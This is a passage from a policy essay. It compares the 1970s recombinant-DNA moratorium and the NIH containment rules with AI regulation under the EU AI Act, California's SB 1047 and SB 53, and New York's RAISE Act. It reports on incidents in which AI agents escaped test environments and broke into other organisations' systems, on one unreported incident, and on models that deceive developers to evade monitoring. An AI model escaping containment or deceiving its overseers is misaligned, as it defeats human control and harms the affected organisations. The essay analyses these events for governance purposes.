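Scientists at a research conference in the summer of 1973 raised the danger of recombinant DNA and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The academy's committee, chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, responded in July 1974 with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in which it asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

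The request had no legal force, and many scientists protested. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied anyway, and calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They included 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions and that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

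The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that containment should match the estimated risk. It described the estimates as likely to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so it recommended starting with strict precautions and adjusting them as evidence came in. It also acknowledged that nobody knew much about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, a subject molecular biologists did not generally study.

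An NIH advisory committee turned the recommendations into detailed rules. David Hogness, who chaired the group that wrote the first draft, had signed the 1974 letter and was putting fruit-fly DNA into bacteria himself. Most of the letters criticizing the committee's July 1975 version called it too lax. A second group revised it, and in December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

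NIH issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, effective the same day. It thought an escape was more likely without rules, so it did not wait months for an environmental review. NIH (1976) described the guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They came less than three years after the first public warning, compared with fifteen years for the rule on failed reactor shutdowns.

### Matching containment to risk

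*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the two kinds of barrier that the guidelines combined. One, physical containment, had four levels. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added limits on who could enter, and P3 required safety cabinets and air pressure low enough that air flowed into the laboratory. A P4 laboratory was sealed off behind airlocks, and workers showered on leaving.

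Biological containment meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive an escape. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain or the DNA that carried the new genes, for example by making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplied. Tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

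The required combination depended on where the foreign DNA came from. For experiments that inserted a random mixture of an organism's genes into *E. coli*, the main requirements were:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Most cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
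| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

The strictest rules applied to DNA from primates because it was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that would affect people. By January 1977, NIH had not certified any EK3 system, so most of that work could be done only in the few P4 laboratories.

The EK2 standard made small accidents fairly safe. If a worker spilled a million bacteria, the expected number still carrying the inserted DNA would be 0.01. But ten litres of dense culture can hold about 10 trillion bacteria, and at the same rate 100,000 of them might survive. The guidelines generally forbade batches above ten litres if the altered bacteria made a harmful product.

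They also forbade some experiments at any scale, including work with DNA from dangerous pathogens, the deliberate insertion of genes for very powerful toxins, and the release of any altered organism into the environment. According to Singer's summary, P4 laboratories and weakened bacteria might well have contained the worst of these organisms, but the consequences of a failure would have been too serious. British guidelines of the same year were similar but did not prohibit any experiment outright.

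The two kinds of barrier were also unlikely to fail together, because a broken air filter would not help a bacterium survive without the nutrient it needed. At the Salem reactor, by contrast, the same poor maintenance had disabled both circuit breakers.

### Conditions on grants, and the failure of legislation

NIH could impose its guidelines without a new law by attaching conditions to its grants. Scientists applying for grants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments and describe their precautions. Their institutions had to set up biohazard committees to certify the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the scientists' judgement. Several other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied the guidelines to the research they funded.

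The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the original guidelines bound only research supported by NIH. Companies could ignore them, although NIH expected most to comply voluntarily. Even among grantees, enforcement relied heavily on scientists' own reporting. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public did not learn of the incident until that autumn.

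Some cities wrote their own rules. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on whether to allow the research at Harvard and MIT. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that added a local biohazards committee and regular inspections, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the research away.

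Bills introduced in Congress in 1977 would have extended federal controls to everyone, including companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to run the system, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave it to the health department. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether cities and states could set stricter rules. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills, arguing that new evidence showed the danger was much smaller than they had feared. Kennedy withdrew support for the Senate bill that autumn, and none of the bills became law.

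Supporters of the legislation had no accident to point to, so they had little to set against that evidence. Supporters of the train-control bill could cite the deaths at Graniteville and Chatsworth. But a law does not always require a disaster. In 1978 Britain used its existing workplace safety legislation to make anyone planning such experiments, including companies, notify the authorities.

### The evidence that loosened the rules

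In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether E. coli K-12 could become dangerous. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not enable it to cause an epidemic. To cause one, a microbe has to settle in the body, withstand its defences, do damage and spread to other people, which takes many genes working together. K-12 had lost several of these abilities over decades in the laboratory. When volunteers in Britain swallowed it, it generally disappeared from their guts within days.

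NIH had made a related argument in 1976. Foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that if altered bacteria made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their natural competitors, they would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. The exception is a gene that helps the bacterium survive, such as one for antibiotic resistance where people are taking antibiotics.

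A more direct test used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice. Working in a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists put the virus's complete DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected, according to results published in 1979. Some other preparations with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end did cause infections when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The risk was therefore very low for K-12, but the experiment could not rule out risk for every combination of microbe and gene.

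NIH published the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, lowering many containment levels and exempting some experiments. In 1980 it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest physical containment level. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, later proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee rejected this in 1982 and kept them compulsory for grantees, but relaxed them further.

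### Whether there was anything to prevent

NIH stated in 1976 that there was "no known instance" of the technique creating a hazardous agent. Berg wrote decades later that researchers had carried on without any major reported incident, according to Quartz. This record alone cannot show whether the precautions prevented harm, as supporters can argue, or there was never any danger, as critics can reply. The risk studies favour the critics' view for most ordinary experiments with K-12, and such work continued at the lowest containment level after 1980 without the feared outbreaks.

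The critics' case is weaker for the experiments that NIH prohibited, because studies of E. coli K-12 reveal little about what would happen if someone added genes to a microbe that already causes disease. The restrictions also let researchers collect the evidence safely, since they ran the polyoma test under containment while checking whether that containment was necessary.

By March 1977, Berg was ambivalent about the pause. According to Distillations, he told an interviewer that it had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would do it again. The pause lasted about seven months for most of the affected work, and NIH relaxed the strictest rules within a few years. Those temporary limits seem reasonable for checking a danger that nobody could estimate in 1974. They would have been much harder to justify if Congress had written the original containment levels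 into a statute, because a statute would have been harder to revise.

### Self-regulation and what it left out

Some historians see Asilomar as an effort by scientists to keep control of their own work. Susan Wright, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, regards it as a political event that endorsed voluntary controls run by the field's main funder. One of the few non-scientists there recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their job was to explain how severely society would punish an escape. Another, Alexander Capron, remembers in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the scientists were mostly excited about getting back to work.

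Scientists' self-interest probably shaped the outcome. Thirteen of the fourteen members of NIH's advisory committee in July 1976 were scientists or physicians, and NIH both promoted and regulated the research, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with nuclear power. But scientists trying only to protect their work would hardly have stopped it first, and the final rules were stricter than those they had proposed. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually led to public distrust.

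The meeting had a narrow agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, notes that it excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the research. Leaving out deliberate misuse was a serious omission, because laboratory precautions could not have dealt with it. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar while its government was building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

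Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the narrow scope also made agreement possible. Scientists could agree about airlocks more easily than about the ethics of altering human embryos. When they later debated altering embryos, they could not agree on a moratorium, even after a Chinese researcher announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

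### How far the comparison with AI holds

At the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025, scientists and historians discussed whether AI could follow the same course. Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments in 1975. Leading AI developers are also few, so the clearer difference is that a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory, while a copied model works equally well on any suitable computer.

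Money and funding are a greater obstacle. Some commercial interests existed in the 1970s. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two signatories of the 1974 letter, were behind a patent application on the technique that same year, and company scientists came to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. But companies had no products to sell yet, and most researchers depended on public grants. Today's leading AI companies compete for customers and don't need a government grant to train a model. A government could attach conditions to the AI it buys, but a company with enough private customers could refuse to sell to it.

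Vermeer adds that genetic engineers broadly agreed about the risks, while AI researchers do not, and concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without such agreement. Companies promptly ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, as did many of its signatories. Vermeer acknowledges that an incident that made catastrophic risk obvious could change this. But the rule would then be a reaction to an incident, whereas the biologists acted without one.

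Parts of the NIH system could still work for AI without a pause. A regulator could match restrictions to estimated risk, start with strict rules and review them every year. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. As a rough equivalent of biological containment, an operator could give an agent passwords that expire every few minutes unless a separate system renews them. An agent that escaped would then soon lose access to the accounts it needed.

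AI rules would be harder to loosen safely than the rules on genetic engineering were. The K-12 strain of E. coli was the same organism in 1980 as in 1975, so each study added to what scientists knew about it. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so evidence that last year's model was safe to run with fewer restrictions may not apply to its successor.

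## The European Union's AI Act: a stop requirement written in advance

The European Union drafted its rules on stopping AI systems before today's agents existed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that draft called for a "stop" button or something similar on "high-risk" systems. The EU adopted the law in June 2024 and was not reacting to a major failure of an AI agent. But the stop requirement has not taken effect yet, and when it does it will not apply to most coding agents.

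### Who must be able to stop what

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because its intended use is on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and so that it halts in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to understand and override its output, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

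The full text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the remaining duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. This is useful because Perez found that past AI incidents most often lacked clear authority to stop a system. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

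High-risk systems must log their activity automatically, and the provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has broken down.

The Act does not specify how quickly a system must halt or what counts as a safe state, because the EU left such details to technical standards. For hiring and most other listed uses, the provider certifies its own compliance (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), much as Knight Capital assessed its own controls and concluded that they complied. National authorities check these systems only once they are on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

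*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a person approve everything an agent does would meet the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. An agent is useful because it can work without constant supervision, and a reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day will probably start clicking through them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings.

### The models that agents run on

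Separate rules cover "general-purpose" models, such as the language models inside most agents. Article 53 requires providers to document each model and to give companies that build on it the information they need. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks these providers must address.

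A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how a company can comply. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that signatories have agreed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

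This is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, so Article 55 does not require any particular means of stopping a model.

### A hiring agent and a coding agent

An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because the Act explicitly lists filtering job applications. The Act exempts some systems that do minor tasks within the listed areas, but not those that profile people, and ranking applicants is a form of profiling. The agent will therefore need a stop mechanism, logs and a trained overseer.

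It is less clear who must meet these requirements when an employer uses a general assistant that nobody sold as a hiring tool. Gardhouse and colleagues say the answer depends largely on how regulators interpret "intended use". *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety test for agents, argues that the duties fall on the assistant's developer even though the employer chose the use. It relies on draft Commission guidance that treats several AI systems working together through linked actions as one high-risk system. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which suggests that the employer is responsible. The employer could shut the assistant down, but it would struggle to document how another company's model works.

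A stop button would not help much with the most likely failure. Suppose the agent handles 300 applications a day and marks down older applicants, and the employer notices after sixty working days. Stopping the agent would protect future applicants, but the agent would already have judged 18,000 people. The logs matter more, because the employer can use them to find those people and review their applications. If the discrimination was serious and on a large scale, the provider would probably have to report it, since the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, gives discriminatory recruitment as an example of a reportable incident.

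A general coding agent can damage another company's systems, but it is not normally high-risk, however much access it has, because programming is not one of the eight areas. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's classification depends on the field in which people use it, not on how it is built. A coding agent's provider must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but Article 14 does not oblige anyone to give the agent a stop mechanism. If the model inside the agent is powerful enough, the model's developer has duties under Article 55, but a small firm that builds an agent on that model usually does not.

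The stop requirement covers hiring, where harm tends to build up over weeks, but not most coding, where an agent can delete a company's database in nine seconds. The main exception to this pattern is critical infrastructure. An agent that acts as a safety component of an electricity network can do damage quickly, and the requirement covers it because the Act classes it as high-risk.

### Sixteen months later

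The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus". A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the political agreement to May 6. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final text is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8. It took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for systems built into products.

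The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. It had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. Key standards were still missing at the time of the proposal, and companies could not be sure how to prove that they complied, as the law firm Cooley explains.

European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the omnibus as a retreat from protections the EU had already enacted. The delay probably also exempts more high-risk systems even after the duties begin, because the Act generally covers systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly.

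Missing standards are a better reason for delaying some duties than others. A company may well need a standard to show that its training data is good enough, but it has less need of one to build a way to switch a system off or to give a named employee the authority to use it. The EU could arguably have kept those two duties on schedule and let companies judge for themselves what counts as a safe state until the standards were ready.

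The four dates are different for the two parts of the Act:

| | High-risk systems (Article 14) | Most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure foreseen | By April 2021, in the Commission's draft | By 2016, in theoretical work on systems that avoid interruption |
| Control required | June 2024 | June 2024, as a duty to reduce risks |
| Requirement took force | Due December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
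| Control worked in practice | Not yet in force | Not yet shown |

Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### The Commission's first inquiries

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces detailed rules, in force since August 10, on how companies must give the Commission access. These powers control who can obtain a model in Europe, but none of them is a kill switch that would halt an agent running on a developer's own computers.

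They arrived just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by July 31. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

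In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

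On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

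The duty to report incidents has had mixed results. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but it filed no formal report about an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a software registry. Outside researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not reported it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted hacking.

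OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident. A "serious incident" under the Act must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent's escape may not qualify if it does little damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

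This is a serious gap in a law meant to prevent disasters. US nuclear regulators learned most about failed shutdowns from Browns Ferry and Salem, where nobody was hurt and the reactors survived. A reporting rule based on the harm done would not have covered either incident.

### Testing before release

The companies' best legal defence is Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. The summer's break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service.

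A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus, because the Act is product legislation and its main concepts concern putting things on the market.

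The Act's wording gives some support to both readings. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an escape would not count. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Scannell's reading seems more natural for a model that no one has released. It is weaker for a model already on sale, and The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved at Hugging Face was the company's flagship. If that model was available in the EU at the time, the exemption may not protect OpenAI.

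Even if the official's reading prevails, the Commission could act on poor containment only after it had failed. Under the American rules on genetic engineering, by contrast, NIH required scientists to have the right laboratory before they began an experiment. The Commission has also made a broader claim, telling Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That would let it check containment before an escape, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce the Act during testing.

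Exempting research makes sense because few university laboratories could afford to treat every experiment as a product. But companies run their most capable models internally before selling them, when they know least about how the models behave. If the exemption ended once a very powerful model had internet access, it would still protect most research, and the Act would cover the tests that went wrong in 2026.

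### What came of legislating early

Having a law in place saved the European Commission a great deal of time. It sent its first formal questions within about a month of OpenAI's disclosure in July, whereas the Act had taken more than three years to get from proposal to adoption. The Commission also had a panel of 60 independent experts, which it convened on October 9 for a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

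But the Commission was using the chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added to the 2021 draft during negotiations, largely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The chapter's broad duty to assess and reduce risks could cover agents that nobody had described in 2021. The older stop requirement depends on a list of uses, and the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Requiring a stop mechanism for general coding agents would therefore take new legislation.

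A weakness of the broad duty is that a company can claim to have met it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can simply announce that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit wants regulators to spell out in advance which measures they could impose, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the fault.

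## California: a shutdown requirement passed, vetoed and left out

The EU's stop requirement depends on how people use an AI system, so it doesn't cover most coding agents. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, whatever the models were used for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, the law he signed in 2025, contains no shutdown requirement.

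### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount of computing.

Under the bill, a developer needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train such a model. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe in detail when it would use this power, which Knight Capital had never done for its trading systems. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

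This was a kill switch for the developer to operate, and it would have stopped everything together. The bill did not require partial interruption or automatic limits, and it did not define "promptly". The switch would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database, and was better suited to a rarer failure, in which a model turns out to be dangerous wherever it runs.

The shutdown requirement would have applied before training began, so it would have covered unreleased models. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has an exemption for research and testing that companies may be able to rely on.

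The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down whatever a customer was running if that customer had rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The smallest cluster the bill covered could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second, so at full speed it would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the training threshold. This second shutdown mechanism resembled the European exchanges' backup power to cancel a trading firm's orders. It would have added little where a developer owned its own data centre.

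The bill did not give the state control of either shutdown mechanism. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, but no official could order a shutdown directly.

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot switch those copies off, and the bill did not require it to, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. For published models, the bill relied mostly on the decision to release. Before releasing the weights, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model, or other people's versions of it, from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Anyone who retrained the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost above $10 million, took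 on a developer's duties for the new version.

The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. If a developer lacked a shutdown capability but had caused no harm or imminent threat, it would mainly have faced a court order to build one.

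### The arguments over the bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it in August after advice from the industry. Among other changes, Wiener dropped a proposed state division for frontier models, as Bustamante recounts. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

Supporters argued that companies' promises were not enough. In a statement published by the California State Senate after the veto, Wiener said that the developers themselves acknowledged the risks, that their voluntary commitments were unenforceable, and that Congress was not meaningfully regulating the companies. Three campaign groups that backed the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill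 SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, was a leading opponent. Rob Sherman, one of its vice presidents, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open models that small businesses depend on, create a patchwork of regulation, and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The worry about open models had some merit, because a developer would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with its model and could not have corrected a mistake after release. Sherman was also right that standards were missing, but as with the EU's delayed rules, this was a weak objection to the shutdown requirement itself.

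Several members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, also wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill. They argued that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and they worried that the bill would hurt American competitiveness.

### The veto

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), dated September 29, the governor gave three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. And it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

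Newsom did not discuss the shutdown requirement in his veto message. A California governor can strike individual items only from spending measures, so he had to accept or reject the bill as a whole.

The complaint about size was fair. A state agency could have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum was written into the bill, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheaper models. That is a reason to cover more models, but the law Newsom signed a year later covers fewer developers.

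Judging a system by the setting in which it is used also leaves gaps, which is why the EU's stop requirement does not cover most coding agents.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and insisted that developers must adopt safety protocols. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required companies that spent $100 million on a model to write safety protocols and follow them.

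### From a duty to a disclosure to nothing

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would study the most capable models (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047 (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. Its principles favoured published information about models, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, but none concerned the ability to stop a model.

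Wiener wrote SB 53 to put those recommendations into law. For a while the bill included a weaker version of the shutdown requirement. In July 2025 Wiener accepted an amendment that would have made developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described this as "a disclosure requirement only". A company could have complied by stating that it had no such ability.

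By September the bill no longer contained the shutdown disclosure clause either. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists many changes legislators had made to narrow the bill and meet opponents' concerns, including removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and simplifying what companies must disclose. The analysis doesn't mention the shutdown clause, so it is unclear who wanted it out or why. Anthropic supported the bill at that stage, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

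Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). The enacted law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A company does not have to promise to keep a shutdown capability, but if it does so in its framework, the state can fine it for breaking that promise.

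SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The EU's rules do not clearly go this far.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

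SB 1047 would have required developers to report more near misses than SB 53 does. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights and a critical failure of controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report that its agent broke into another company's computers if the agent injured no one and didn't deceive the developer, unless the damage passed $1 billion.

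### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version included independent audits and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing on changes with legislators, because the original would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

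New York's amended Act largely copies California's. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter. The main differences are that New York's reporting deadline is shorter and its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules. The New York penalties below come from a summary of the amending bill by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

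| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

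New York's rulemaking power could matter more than the deadline, because it may let a regulator ask for details that legislators left out. No California agency has a comparable power. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, starting by January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymized incident summaries until 2027, so the public cannot yet see what the first year of reporting produced. Both state laws may be short-lived, because some federal bills would override them.

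### How much evidence a rule needs

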